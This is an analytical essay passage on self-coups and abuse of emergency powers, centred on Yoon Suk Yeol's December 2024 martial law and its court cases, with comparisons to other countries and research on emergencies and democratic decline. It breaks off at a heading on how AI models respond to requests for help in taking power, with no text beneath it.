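Article 77 of the constitution allows martial law only "in time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency", according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation, *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*. The president must also need troops to meet a military necessity or keep public order. Under the more severe form of martial law, which Yoon declared, the government may take special measures affecting warrants, freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association, and the powers of the executive and the courts. The article does not list the National Assembly's powers among them.

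Article 77 requires the president to notify the Assembly of martial law without delay and to lift it if a majority of all members, 151 out of 300, asks him to. It sets no time limit on martial law and does not require the Assembly's approval at the start, so on paper it is a weaker safeguard than South Africa's emergency clause. It depends almost entirely on whether the members can hold one vote.

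Yoon said he was acting to eradicate "pro-North anti-state forces" and "to protect the free constitutional order". His main evidence, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon Declares 'Emergency Martial Law'*, was the Assembly's impeachment motions and budget cuts. Like Fujimori, he claimed to be defending the constitution against a legislature that the constitution had created, calling the Assembly a "den of criminals" and a "monster" that was destroying the liberal democratic system. Nine days later, in a speech reported in The Diplomat's *In Defiant Address, Yoon Denies Treason Charges, Vows to Fight on* (2024), he implied that by anti-state forces he had meant the Democratic Party.

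The decree repeated this claim in legal form. RNZ's *Full text of South Korea's martial law decree* (2024) gives the decree's aim as protecting "liberal democracy" from anti-state forces. The decree banned all political activity, including that of the Assembly, local councils and parties. It also put the media under military control, banned strikes and threatened violators with arrest without a warrant. Its second item prohibited "all acts that deny or attempt to overthrow the liberal democratic system". This clause expresses the doctrine of militant democracy, and it was aimed at a party that had just won an election.

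Another item ordered striking doctors back to work within 48 hours. Trainee doctors had walked out months earlier over plans to admit more medical students, a dispute unrelated to North Korea or rebellion.

The ban on the Assembly's activity was the decree's clearest breach of Article 77. It forbade members to hold the vote that obliges the president to end martial law, which was the only quick way to end it. Unlike Hindenburg, Yoon could not dissolve a parliament that might overturn his decree, so he relied on the ban and on soldiers to enforce it.

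### The preparations

Much of what is known about the planning comes from Yoon's indictment and other investigation records, which The Korea Times' *How Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law unfolded* arranges by date. These records include accusations that no court has confirmed in a final ruling.

Prosecutors say Yoon sounded out four senior security officials at a secret meeting in late March or early April 2024, telling them that emergency powers were the only way forward and that "the military must step up". The four included Kim Yong-hyun, then head of the presidential guard, and Yeo In-hyung, who commanded military counterintelligence. At a dinner in early August, Yoon told Kim and Yeo that existing law gave him no way to deal with certain politicians and trade unionists. He made Kim defence minister in September.

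Kim started drafting after Yoon complained about the Assembly again on 24 November. By 1 December, when Yoon asked how he could mobilise troops, Kim had prepared a declaration, the decrees, an address to the nation and a report on the available forces. Yoon removed a night-time curfew from the drafts and approved the final version the next day. Noh Sang-won, a former intelligence commander and by then a civilian, met intelligence officers at a fast-food restaurant to plan the takeover of the National Election Commission, where Yoon hoped to find proof of fraud in the April election.

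On the evening of 3 December, Yoon and Kim gave the national and Seoul police chiefs written instructions that included blockading the Assembly. A presidential security official asked ChatGPT about martial law around the time of the declaration.

Cho Eun-suk, the special counsel who took over the investigation in 2025, concluded that preparations for martial law began by October 2023. According to Yoon Min-sik (2025), in *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*, Cho concluded that the president meant to suspend the Assembly, hand its powers to an emergency legislative body and eliminate his opponents. Cho's team thought he also hoped to end the legal troubles of his wife, Kim Keon Hee, but conceded that this was probably not his main motive, since many of the allegations against her had not yet surfaced in October 2023.

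Peoples Dispatch's *Former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to life* reports that the court that convicted Yoon of insurrection gave him credit at sentencing because it did not find that the insurrection was planned. Some of the special counsel's early evidence of planning is thin. At a dinner in November 2022, Yoon reportedly said that he had emergency powers and would "sweep them all away", which may have been only an angry boast. The drafts, troop reports and police instructions from the last ten days are much stronger evidence, but they are also consistent with a plan that Kim put together in a rush.

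The arrest lists are better established. The Constitutional Court found that Kim told Yeo to locate the Speaker and 14 party leaders for possible arrest. The people to be located also included a former chief justice and another recently retired Supreme Court judge. The Court also found that Yoon telephoned a deputy director of the intelligence service and told him to support Yeo's command. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, testified within a week of martial law that the armed forces had asked the police to help find and detain 15 people.

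The justice minister, Park Sung-jae, told the immigration chief to have the official in charge of exit bans report for work, and told the head of the correctional service to check how much room the prisons had. Either order could seem routine, and a minister might give both in a real emergency. The Seoul High Court nonetheless ruled that each amounted to playing a key role in an insurrection, because Park knew the decree was unlawful and took steps to carry it out. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* reports that the judges cut his sentence from 25 years to nine. They acquitted him over a third instruction, to review whether to send prosecutors to a martial law investigation body.

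### A cabinet meeting in name only

The constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate on martial law, and the prime minister and the relevant ministers must countersign the president's act. According to prosecutors, Yoon at first summoned only six cabinet members and called six more after Prime Minister Han Duck-soo suggested a proper meeting.

Six of the ministers who came pleaded with him, warning that "seventy years of democracy will be wiped out". Kim replied that the military was already on standby and that it was too late to change course. An eleventh minister arrived at 10.17 p.m., which made a quorum. Yoon told them his decision, left the room, and was on television within minutes.

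South Korea's Supreme Court issued the final ruling on this meeting on 9 July 2026, upholding Yoon's seven-year sentence. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that the lower court had found that Yoon violated the ministers' right to deliberate, including that of nine he did not invite or told too late. He had also falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse, later destroyed it, and used his guards to resist arrest.

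In a related case, prosecutors accused Yoon of perjury for testifying that he had always meant to call enough ministers for a cabinet meeting. The Seoul High Court acquitted him because he seemed to have wanted "to meet the minimum requirements for declaring martial law", in the words quoted by the Korea JoongAng Daily reporter Han Young-hye. The Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal on 26 November 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Cựu Tổng thống Hàn Quốc được giảm án*. The two rulings are compatible because Yoon wanted a quorum but not a discussion.

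India tried to prevent a repeat of its 1975 emergency by requiring a written cabinet decision before another could be declared. South Korea already had a similar rule, but it delayed Yoon only until the eleventh minister arrived to make a quorum. The rule was more useful afterwards, because the violation was easy to prove when the proclamation was unsigned and many people had witnessed the meeting.

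### How the members reached the chamber

The Assembly needed 151 members to lift martial law, and Yoon's orders were meant to keep attendance below that number. According to Human Rights Watch, Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, who led the special forces team at the building, said senior commanders had ordered him to prevent more than 150 members from gathering. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon called the national police chief six times and the chief ordered a complete blockade. Yoon also told the army's special warfare command and others to "break down the door and pull out those inside". Some members climbed over the fence, and others never got in. Of the 190 who voted, 18 belonged to Yoon's People Power Party.

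Several officers slowed the operation. An officer at the Capital Defense Command, which controls the restricted airspace over central Seoul, withheld clearance from the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the same command testified that his superior had ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the National Assembly building. He said he had told the troops following him not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands.

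Soldiers were inside or around the National Assembly building for about an hour before the vote, and the members could hardly have finished it if the soldiers had used all the force available to them. This supports the officers' accounts of their own reluctance, although officers have a strong motive to remember being reluctant once a coup has failed. The Constitutional Court likewise credited the vote to "citizens' resistance" and to how passively the soldiers and police carried out their orders.

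In Brazil, the army and air force commanders refused Bolsonaro before he signed anything. Yoon's senior commanders readied their forces as he wished, and much of the resistance came from colonels and ordinary soldiers after the operation had begun. Stopping the attempt that late was far riskier, because a few more obedient officers might have prevented the vote.

### The drones over Pyongyang

In October 2024, two months before martial law, South Korean military drones flew over Pyongyang. Investigators dated the flights to the nights of 3, 6 and 9 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trial begins for former South Korean president Yoon over Pyongyang drone allegations*. On 11 October North Korea accused the South of dropping propaganda leaflets and published photographs of a drone. It then resumed sending balloons filled with rubbish across the border but did not attack.

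Prosecutors charged Yoon, Kim Yong-hyun and Yeo with aiding the enemy and abuse of power. They argued that the three men had wanted North Korea to retaliate so that Yoon could cite the attack as grounds for martial law. A memo on Yeo's phone describes a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" and continues, "we must either create instability or exploit instability when it arises". The memo shows what Yeo was thinking but does not by itself prove that Yoon ordered anything.

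Yoon's lawyers said the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish balloons North Korea had already sent. Yoon also objected to facing trial twice for what the special counsel described as one plan, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court issues new warrants in Pyongyang drone case* (2025). The balloons could plausibly have prompted a reply, such as a secret leaflet drop, but they do not explain Yeo's memo.

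The trial court sentenced Yoon to 30 years on charges over a drone incursion into North Korea. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced this to 23 years but upheld the main finding. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports the judges' view that Yoon had approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law, and that trying to trigger North Korean provocations was "highly reprehensible".

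The High Court reduced the sentence on two points of law. It held that aiding the enemy requires actual harm to the country's military interests, whereas the trial court had accepted a risk of harm as sufficient. Shin and Lee report in *Court cuts Yoon’s sentence to 23 years* that the judges also found too little evidence that the flights had endangered South Korean lives and property. They still convicted Yoon because they found that the operation had damaged military interests. They also treated the two charges as a single offence, as ABC Color's *Tribunal rebaja a 23 años la condena al expresidente surcoreano* (2026) explains. The Supreme Court has yet to rule on the case.

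If the finding in the drone ruling stands, South Korea is a clearer case of a staged pretext than Germany in 1933, where most historians think the government exploited a fire it had not set. But the staging failed. Yoon declared martial law without the North Korean attack he had allegedly been waiting for, and had to cite impeachment motions and a budget bill as justification instead. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the insurrection court's view that planning had not been proven, because trying to provoke a crisis in October would mean Yoon was already preparing to use one.

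### Why the Constitutional Court removed Yoon

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025 in a final 8–0 ruling.

Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* reproduces the summary that the court read out, in which the judges tested each of Yoon's reasons against the facts of December 2024. Only two of the many impeachments he complained about were still in progress, against a prosecutor and the head of the broadcasting regulator. The laws he objected to were not in force, because he had sent them back or had not yet promulgated them. The disputed budget was for the following year and had passed only in committee. The judges held that suspicions of election fraud do not amount to a crisis, and noted that the election commission had fixed most of the security weaknesses before the vote.

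In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong draws out the general rule that martial law requires an actual crisis that the police cannot handle alone, and that a president's own sense of crisis is not enough. This test is demanding, but it is the one the text of Article 77 supports. Päts would have failed it as well as Yoon, since the Estonian police found no evidence of the revolution that he said was imminent.

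The court also found that Yoon had sent troops into the election commission without a warrant and had intimidated sitting judges by having former ones tracked. He argued that martial law had ended too quickly to do any damage. The judges replied that it had ended quickly because other people resisted, and that this did not make his conduct less serious.

The Constitutional Court's justices accepted that Yoon sincerely thought the National Assembly was abusing its power, and said his view deserved political respect. They also said the Assembly should have sought compromise. But Yoon could have contested the impeachments before the court and vetoed the bills without using soldiers.

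According to Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, the judges' ruling cited earlier abuses of martial law in 1952, the 1970s and 1980. One of these was a successful self-coup in October 1972, when President Park Chung-hee declared martial law, dissolved the Assembly and replaced the constitution. Won notes that Korean courts condemned the emergency decrees of that period only after democracy returned, when the rulers who issued them were long gone.

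### The life sentence and the "warning" defence

The criminal judges had to decide whether Yoon's breach of the constitution was also an insurrection. Korean law defines insurrection as a riot intended to subvert the constitution, and subversion includes using force to make a constitutional body unable to function. On 19 February 2026 Judge Jee Kui-youn of the Seoul Central District Court found Yoon guilty and sentenced him to life in prison. Yoon has appealed this first-instance ruling.

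Jee based the conviction on what Yoon did with the troops, saying, "The essence of this case is that troops were sent to the National Assembly", as translated in the law blog post *Former President Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026). He found that Yoon had intended "to paralyze the assembly for a considerable period", according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison*. He did not accept that an unlawful declaration of martial law is automatically an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that he feared such a rule would make presidents hesitate to use the army when the country was really in danger.

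This is a sensible place to draw the line. A president who declares martial law because he misjudged a threat can lose his office, but he commits the graver crime when he uses force against the body that could correct the mistake.

Yoon's main defence is that he never meant to govern by martial law, only to warn the opposition and appeal to the public. "Nothing actually happened in this case", he told the Constitutional Court. The best evidence for his account is that martial law lasted six hours, nobody died, and he lifted it when the Assembly demanded it. The district court agreed with him that the constitution offers too few ways to break a deadlock between the president and the Assembly.

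Yoon's orders are hard to reconcile with his claim that martial law was only a warning. A warning did not require dragging members out of the chamber before they could vote, and the decree had no expiry date. The claim also implies that martial law was unlawful, because Article 77 of the constitution requires a military necessity and a warning is not one. The Constitutional Court likewise held that a warning is not a lawful purpose of martial law.

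Jee also treated Yoon's talk of warning the country about the Assembly's "anti-state" acts as proof that he meant to paralyse it. This inference is weaker than the rest of the judgment, since someone can want to give such a warning without wanting to stop the Assembly from working. The conviction does not depend on it, because the orders to seal the building and arrest party leaders are more direct evidence of intent.

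### Where the cases stand

The table gives the main rulings on Yoon and his ministers as of early December 2026.

| Defendant and case | First instance | Appeal | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon, cabinet meeting and resisting arrest | 5 years | 7 years | Upheld 7 years, July 2026 |
| Yoon, perjury | Acquitted | Acquitted | Upheld the acquittal, November 2026 |
| Yoon, insurrection | Life | Verdict due 26 January 2027 | – |
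| Yoon, drones | 30 years | 23 years | No ruling |
| Kim Yong-hyun (defence), insurrection | 30 years | Prosecutors seek life | – |
| Kim Yong-hyun, drones | 30 years | 23 years | No ruling |
| Park Sung-jae (justice), insurrection | 25 years | 9 years | No ruling |
| Han Duck-soo (prime minister), helping to legitimise the decree | 23 years | He appealed | – |

Han was convicted of trying to legitimize the decree by pushing it through the cabinet meeting, falsifying records and lying under oath, according to Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law*. The district court also sentenced Noh to 18 years and police chief Cho Ji-ho to 12, and acquitted two other defendants.

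Yoon's supporters regard the trials as political revenge. Jang Dong-hyuk, the leader of the People Power Party, accused the new government of controlling the courts. The suspicion is understandable, because Yoon's rival Lee Jae-myung, who led the Democratic Party on the night of martial law, won the presidency in June 2025. But the Constitutional Court had ruled unanimously against Yoon two months before that election. Since then, judges have acquitted Yoon of perjury, shortened his sentence in the drone case and cut Park's by almost two-thirds, which would be unlikely if Lee controlled the courts.

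The Seoul High Court will rule on the insurrection charge on 26 January 2027. The special counsel has again asked for the death penalty, although South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997. In his final statement, reported in The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, Yoon argued that declaring martial law is not in itself an insurrection. The trial judge had agreed with that but convicted him for sending the troops, so he can be acquitted only if the appeal judges view the deployment differently.

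## What the cases share and where they differ

Hitler, whose emergency lasted twelve years, and Yoon, whose emergency lasted six hours, both said they were protecting the state from people who wanted to destroy it. The leaders in the other seven cases made similar claims. The table compares all nine cases on eight moves, although two of these, the event the leader cited and the threat to his own position, are circumstances rather than actions. A dash means the evidence for a move is absent or very weak.

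| Case | Enemy inside the state | Trigger | Article cited, conditions broken | Oversight body disabled | Called temporary, then extended | Arrests or censorship prepared | Personal threat | Vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 1933 | – | Exaggerated; staging disputed | Disputed | Reichstag, dissolved beforehand | No end date; lasted until 1945 | Arrests began before the decree | Election | Enabling Act |
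| Estonia 1934 | – | Exaggerated | Yes | Parliament, from October | Yes | Arrest list | Election | Parliament; plebiscite |
| India 1975 | – | Exaggerated | Only the cabinet rule | Courts, in part | No end date; lasted 21 months | Probably | Court judgment | Parliament |
| Peru 1992 | Congress, courts | Real | – | Congress, courts | Congress never returned | Yes | Congressional inquiry | Referendum |
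| Guatemala 1993 | Congress, courts | Unclear | – | Both, for days | – | Reported | – | – |
| Tunisia 2021 | Parliament | Real, but mostly not new | Yes | Parliament | Yes | Unproven | – | Referendum |
| Brazil 2022 | Electoral court | Alleged | Yes, in the draft | Planned | – | In an earlier draft | Lost election | – |
| Peru 2022 | Congress, courts | Exaggerated | – | Attempted | – | – | Removal vote | – |
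| South Korea 2024 | National Assembly | Exaggerated; alleged staging failed | Yes | Attempted | – | Yes | – | – |

Some of these entries are debatable. Lawyers can disagree, for example, about whether Hindenburg violated the conditions of Article 48. In Guatemala, Serrano said he was fighting corruption, and it is hard to tell how much he exaggerated the problem.

### The empty cells

Most of the dashes for extension and later votes belong to the four attempts that failed. Serrano and Castillo both planned to change the constitution but lost office first, so the dashes are not a sign of restraint. A later vote followed all five successes and none of the four failures, but it is useless as a warning because it comes after the leader has won.

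Fujimori, Serrano and Castillo are marked with a dash under legal article cited because none of them relied on an emergency clause. Their breaches were easier to recognise than Saied's because nobody had to check their actions against a list of conditions.

Leaders in these cases often faced a personal threat, but not always. Saied faced only the remote possibility that a future court might remove him, and investigators concluded that the legal troubles of Yoon's wife were probably not his main motive. The election is also weaker evidence of a threat to Hitler than it looks, since he had asked for it himself. Preparation does not guarantee success. Yoon prepared a great deal and still failed, as did Castillo, who prepared almost nothing.

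The most informative difference is whether the leader blamed an enemy inside the state. Hitler, Päts and Gandhi blamed movements outside the government, and each got a parliamentary majority to approve the measures. The other six leaders accused the institution that could have stopped them. Whom a leader blames is therefore a good guide to what that leader will do next. A leader who calls the parliament or the electoral court the danger can present closing it as the remedy, and will probably need soldiers to do it.

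Disabling an oversight body is the only action recorded for all nine cases, although India's entry is partial because parliament and the courts stayed open. This is unsurprising because all nine are takeovers or attempted takeovers, which almost by definition involve taking power from other institutions. To be a useful warning sign, the action would also have to be rare in lawful emergencies.

### Which armies go along

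An observer could not have predicted from the eight moves alone, on the first evening, which attempts would succeed. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that military support distinguishes successful self-coups from failed ones. This fits the six cases in which the leader moved against another branch of the state. The armies of Peru in 1992 and Tunisia in 2021 obeyed, while in the four failed attempts officers refused, changed sides or stalled. The finding is less useful for Germany and India, where the police made the arrests and parliament approved.

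In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, published in the Journal of Democracy, the political scientist Sharan Grewal argues that powerful, politicised armies are the most likely to stage their own coups, while weaker and less political ones are more likely to help a president stage one. Part of the reason is self-interest, because an army that has long had little money or influence is easy to win over. Before July 2021, Saied made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of much of the pandemic response and promoted its top officers to ranks they had rarely held.

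The professionalism that protects an elected president from a military coup can also help him carry out a self-coup, because officers who have learned to stay out of politics may think that refusing him is itself political. A Tunisian general told Grewal that calling the president's order unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena".

According to Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization*, Grewal developed the theory from 140 interviews each in Egypt and Tunisia before turning to global data, so Tunisia cannot count as a test of it. Guatemala and Brazil fit the theory, since both armies had a long history in politics and refused the president. Peru fits badly, because its army had governed the country from 1968 to 1980 yet occupied Congress for Fujimori. In 2022 the Peruvian forces cited the constitution's two-cabinet rule when they refused Castillo,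 so professionalism can also be a reason to disobey. The South Korean colonels who slowed the operation against the Assembly are further evidence of this.

Incentives from abroad may also affect whether an army supports a self-coup. Grewal notes that the United States cut military aid to Tunisia only gradually and only by half, whereas American pressure reportedly persuaded Brazil's generals not to support Bolsonaro. He wants Washington's rules on suspending aid after coups to cover executive aggrandizement as well. The threat of losing aid would presumably work better on armies that depend on it than on a large army funded at home.

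### Ukraine and Portugal

Ukraine has been under martial law since 24 February 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion. President Volodymyr Zelensky proposes each extension, now 90 days long, and parliament votes on it. *Ukraine extends martial law and mobilization until May 4* (2026) reports that 330 members voted for the eighteenth extension in January 2026, with one against and one abstention. Votes in favour have since fallen to 313 in July (Eruygur, *Ukraine’s parliament votes to extend martial law, mobilization*, 2026) and 293 on 26 October, when parliament extended martial law until 29 January 2027 (UNN, *Parliament supported the extension of martial law in Ukraine*, 2026).

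Ukraine's emergency has a real and visible trigger. The enemy is a foreign army, and parliament still sits. But Ukraine shares one of the eight moves, since a temporary power has grown through 21 extensions. Zelensky also benefits, because he and the current parliament both won office in 2019 and the country has not held a national election since the invasion.

Another reason for caution is that parliament passed the October extension on the day Zelensky submitted it, which left little time for scrutiny. Gândul's *Ucraina prelungeşte legea marţială şi mobilizarea generală până în ianuarie 2027* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he said martial law could end only once Ukraine had effective security guarantees. His fear is sensible after an invasion, but this condition also makes the end of the emergency depend on what other governments will promise.

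Extending emergency powers is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, and who decides on the extension matters much more. Päts and Saied extended their own powers by decree, whereas Zelensky needs parliament's approval every three months and could lose the vote. But a vote is a real check only if the members who would vote no can attend, and some could not in Germany in 1933 or India in 1975.

Portugal's first pandemic emergency is an easier case because it ended on time. The Portuguese constitution limits a state of emergency to 15 days at a time. The president needs parliament's authorisation to declare or renew one, and the government rather than the president exercises most of the powers. President Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa declared the emergency on 18 March 2020, renewed it twice with parliament's consent, and let it lapse on 2 May. He declared a second in November as infections rose,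 and it lasted until 30 April 2021. Portugal held its presidential election on schedule that January, during the second emergency.

This arrangement comes close to Rossiter's rule that nobody should give himself emergency powers. Portugal also had advantages that other countries may lack. Few people doubted that the virus was dangerous, and a pandemic gives a government less reason to treat its opponents as the threat.

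Other governments used the same pandemic differently. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) compared emergency measures with nine democratic standards. A government violated them if, for instance, it expanded executive power without a time limit and oversight, restricted the media, or limited the legislature or the courts out of proportion to the crisis. One severe violation was enough to put a country at high risk of democratic decline. A postponed election did not count as a violation in itself, provided the opposition still had a fair chance.

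An index published in April 2020 rated 47 countries at low risk of democratic decline during the pandemic, 34 at medium risk and 48 at high risk. It left out closed autocracies because they had little democracy to lose. The 47 low-risk countries are good evidence that a government can respond to a grave danger without disabling the institutions that oversee it. But the ratings date from the first weeks of the pandemic, so they are forecasts rather than results. The index also moved a country up a risk level if its democracy was already declining, whatever its emergency measures were, so it is a poor guide to the effect of the measures alone.

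### How often emergencies harm democracy

Most states of emergency are lawful, at least formally. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classifies 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break the constitution.

Unconstitutional emergencies were also more likely where the constitution required a second chamber to approve a state of emergency, perhaps because each extra requirement gives an impatient government another rule to break. Removing the requirement might only make the same conduct lawful, so the finding does not show that second chambers make emergencies more dangerous.

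As India showed, a lawful emergency can still endanger democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) examined sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

An earlier version of the research, described in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), produced a smaller figure. It combined records of declared emergencies with assessments of democracy by more than 3,000 country experts, which included 54 episodes in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After allowing for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, it found that democracies with an emergency were 59 per cent more likely to decline. Of the democracies where an emergency and a significant decline coincided, 86 per cent eventually collapsed.

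The 59 and 75 per cent figures are relative increases, so the actual danger depends on how common decline is to begin with. If two democracies in a hundred would normally begin to decline in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would raise that to three and a half, and the great majority still would not decline. The 86 per cent figure covers only democracies that were already in significant decline, so it is weak evidence about the average emergency.

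It is also unclear how much of the increase the emergencies caused. Wars, riots and economic crises can both damage a democracy and lead its government to declare an emergency. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare one because it is convenient, and banning emergencies would only make him find another method. An expert who sees a government restrict protests under an emergency may also lower the country's democracy score for that reason alone, so part of the link could come from how democracy is scored. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019) acknowledges some of this in its subtitle, which calls emergencies both a "symptom" and an "accelerator" of decline.

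Their results fit the idea that emergencies help leaders who want more power, but cannot show how many declines would have happened anyway. The finding is a reason to examine a particular proclamation more closely, but not enough to presume bad faith.

The political scientists Djuve and Knutsen used global data from the last two centuries and found that economic crises raise the risk of regime change led by the incumbent about as much as they raise the risk of a coup. The link was clear for changes that left the country as democratic as before or less so. One of their examples is Fujimori's self-coup, which followed a long economic slump. They suggest that frightened citizens accept extreme measures more readily, which makes it easier for a leader to blame a common enemy.

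A real crisis does not guarantee honest motives. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, survived a military coup attempt in July 2016. According to Good Authority, during the state of emergency that followed, his government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The coup attempt justified arresting its organisers, but it is hard to believe that so many people had taken part.

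### Poland's two defenders of the constitution

In October 2026, opposing sides in a dispute over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal each claimed to be defending the constitutional order. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the Tribunal's 15 judges for single nine-year terms. The conflict began in 2015, when an outgoing majority elected five judges in its last days and a new majority led by the Law and Justice party (PiS) contested them and elected five others. Gândul's *Ce este „Curtea Constituțională” din Polonia* reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk's government, which replaced PiS in December 2023, has not published the Tribunal's rulings since 2024 because it regards the court as improperly constituted.

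In 2026 the Sejm elected new judges to the Constitutional Tribunal. President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of PiS, accepted the oaths of only some of them. Gândul reports that he accepted three out of eight, while Republic World's *Poland President Accuses Tusk Government Of 'Forcible Takeover' Of Constitutional Tribunal* reports that he refused three out of six. Judges he refused took their oath in the Sejm instead, and the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former PiS deputy minister, kept them from working.

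On 30 October one of these judges, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced that she had suspended Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month and taken charge. According to UA.News' *Anna Korwin-Piotrowska to head Poland’s Constitutional Tribunal* (2026), the stated grounds were that the two men had excluded elected judges since 9 April, obstructed a meeting on the 2027 budget and chosen panels of judges unlawfully. At her request, police surrounded the building but did not enter it. According to Exame's *Entenda a crise constitucional que expõe disputa pelo poder na Polônia* (2026), hundreds of people protested outside, and police said they had detained three of them.

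The government says it was helping a captured court to work again. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said Święczkowski had stopped the "duly elected majority" of judges from ruling on cases or even adopting a budget. Tusk said that after years of lawlessness under PiS, restoring the rule of law was a duty that required "decisive action".

Nawrocki said the government had taken a constitutional body by force. He cut short a trip to Senegal and spent most of the night inside the Tribunal. Yeni Şafak's *Polish president declares constitutional order violated after tribunal standoff* describes a video in which Korwin-Piotrowska told him that she and her colleagues were Tribunal judges, and he answered that they were not. He let Sochański into the building and called for the police to leave. He also said the head of the Supreme Court agreed that the takeover was unlawful. A social media account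 still controlled by the old leadership accused the other side of a coup d'état.

Opinion outside the two camps was mixed. Former presidents of the Tribunal supported the change of leadership and criticised Nawrocki, according to iDNES.cz's *Bývalí předsedové polského ústavního soudu podpořili změny ve vedení. Naopak kritizovali Nawrockého* (2026). The European Commission urged Nawrocki to accept the new judges. But the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw called the legal basis for removing the leadership doubtful and asked the parties to find a common solution.

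Nawrocki's refusal to swear in the judges is hard to defend. The constitution lets the Sejm choose the judges, and only a 2016 law requires them to take the oath before the president. He used a ceremonial role to block the Sejm's choices, much as Saied blocked ministers by refusing to swear them in. Nawrocki can reply that the 2016 law is still in force and that the judges did not comply with it, but he prevented them from complying.

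The Polish government's reasoning is circular. Only a lawful judge of the Tribunal could suspend its president, and the dispute was about whether Korwin-Piotrowska was one. Guatemala's judges were in a similar position when they struck down the decree that had dismissed them, but the doubt about their authority came from the decree itself, whereas in Poland the doubt had existed for months.

The EU's Court of Justice, the closest to a neutral outside authority here, held in December 2025 that the Tribunal no longer met the standards of an independent court, partly because of irregularities in three judges' appointments. Because the ruling came ten months before the suspensions, it is better evidence than anything either side said in October. It supports the government's view that the Tribunal needed repair, but not necessarily the method the government chose.

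Infobae's *Crisis política en Polonia* (2026) reported on 26 November that a disciplinary court within the Tribunal had later extended Święczkowski's suspension to twelve months. The dispute therefore shows three signs: an enemy inside the state's institutions, police around an oversight body, and a temporary measure that was extended. These signs cannot settle who was right, because each side says the other had already disabled the Tribunal. It is still too early to call the episode a self-coup, because the Sejm is sitting, a parliamentary election is due in 2027, and a judge rather than Tusk formally imposed the suspension. The case against the government would become much stronger if it used the new leadership to escape unfavourable rulings or delay the election.

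### Takeovers that need no emergency

A leader with a large enough majority can avoid most of the eight moves. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, collects recent examples in its article *Autocracy by legal means* (2026). In July 2026 President Emmerson Mnangagwa of Zimbabwe signed an amendment that extended his term and parliament's from five years to seven and moved the next general election from 2028 to 2030. It also gave parliament, instead of voters, the power to choose the president. Mnangagwa's supporters point out that the two-term limit still applies.

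Djibouti's parliament voted unanimously in October 2025 to abolish the age limit for presidents. Six months later President Ismaïl Omar Guelleh, aged 78, won a sixth term with an official 97.8 per cent of the vote. Chad also abolished presidential term limits in October 2025, and its government described the changes as technical.

None of these three changes required the president to close parliament or declare an emergency. He also didn't have to break the conditions of a legal article, because parliament rewrote the article first. The personal motive is still visible, since each amendment benefited the man in office. CIVICUS also reports repression of people who opposed such changes, so there can be coercion even without soldiers at the parliament.

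The process took longer in El Salvador. In 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party used its legislative majority to replace the attorney general and the judges of the constitutional chamber. The new judges reinterpreted the ban on consecutive terms, and Bukele won re-election in 2024. The legislature abolished term limits in July 2025. Taking over the court was more useful to Bukele than closing it, because the court could then approve what he did. El Salvador also declared a state of emergency against criminal gangs in March 2022 and renewed it monthly, but the judges had already been replaced.

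Governments can claim an emergency to similar effect without formally declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute compared five formerly stable democracies and found three ways emergencies had contributed to their decline. Governments used formal emergency powers, gave themselves equivalent powers under ordinary law, or described particular measures as too urgent for normal procedure. Looking only for formal declarations would miss the second and third methods.

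Laebens's test for executive aggrandizement catches more of these cases because it does not require the executive to use any particular method. It requires a significant decline within five years in at least one of five indicators of checks by other state bodies, such as purges of judges, and at least one of seven indicators of electoral and public accountability, such as censorship. However, the indicators come from yearly expert surveys, so they can confirm a pattern but are unlikely to help anyone on the night a president sends troops to parliament.

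Gradual takeover is also less reliable for the leader than its best-known examples suggest. Researchers have paid most attention to countries such as Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela, where democracy was badly damaged. In Laebens's wider set of 26 cases, only a minority ended in democratic breakdown, and in most the leader eventually lost office against his will. Chin and Wright find a much higher success rate for self-coups, but the figures are not directly comparable, because a leader can succeed in a self-coup and still fall years later, as Fujimori did.

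## How AI models respond to requests for help in taking power

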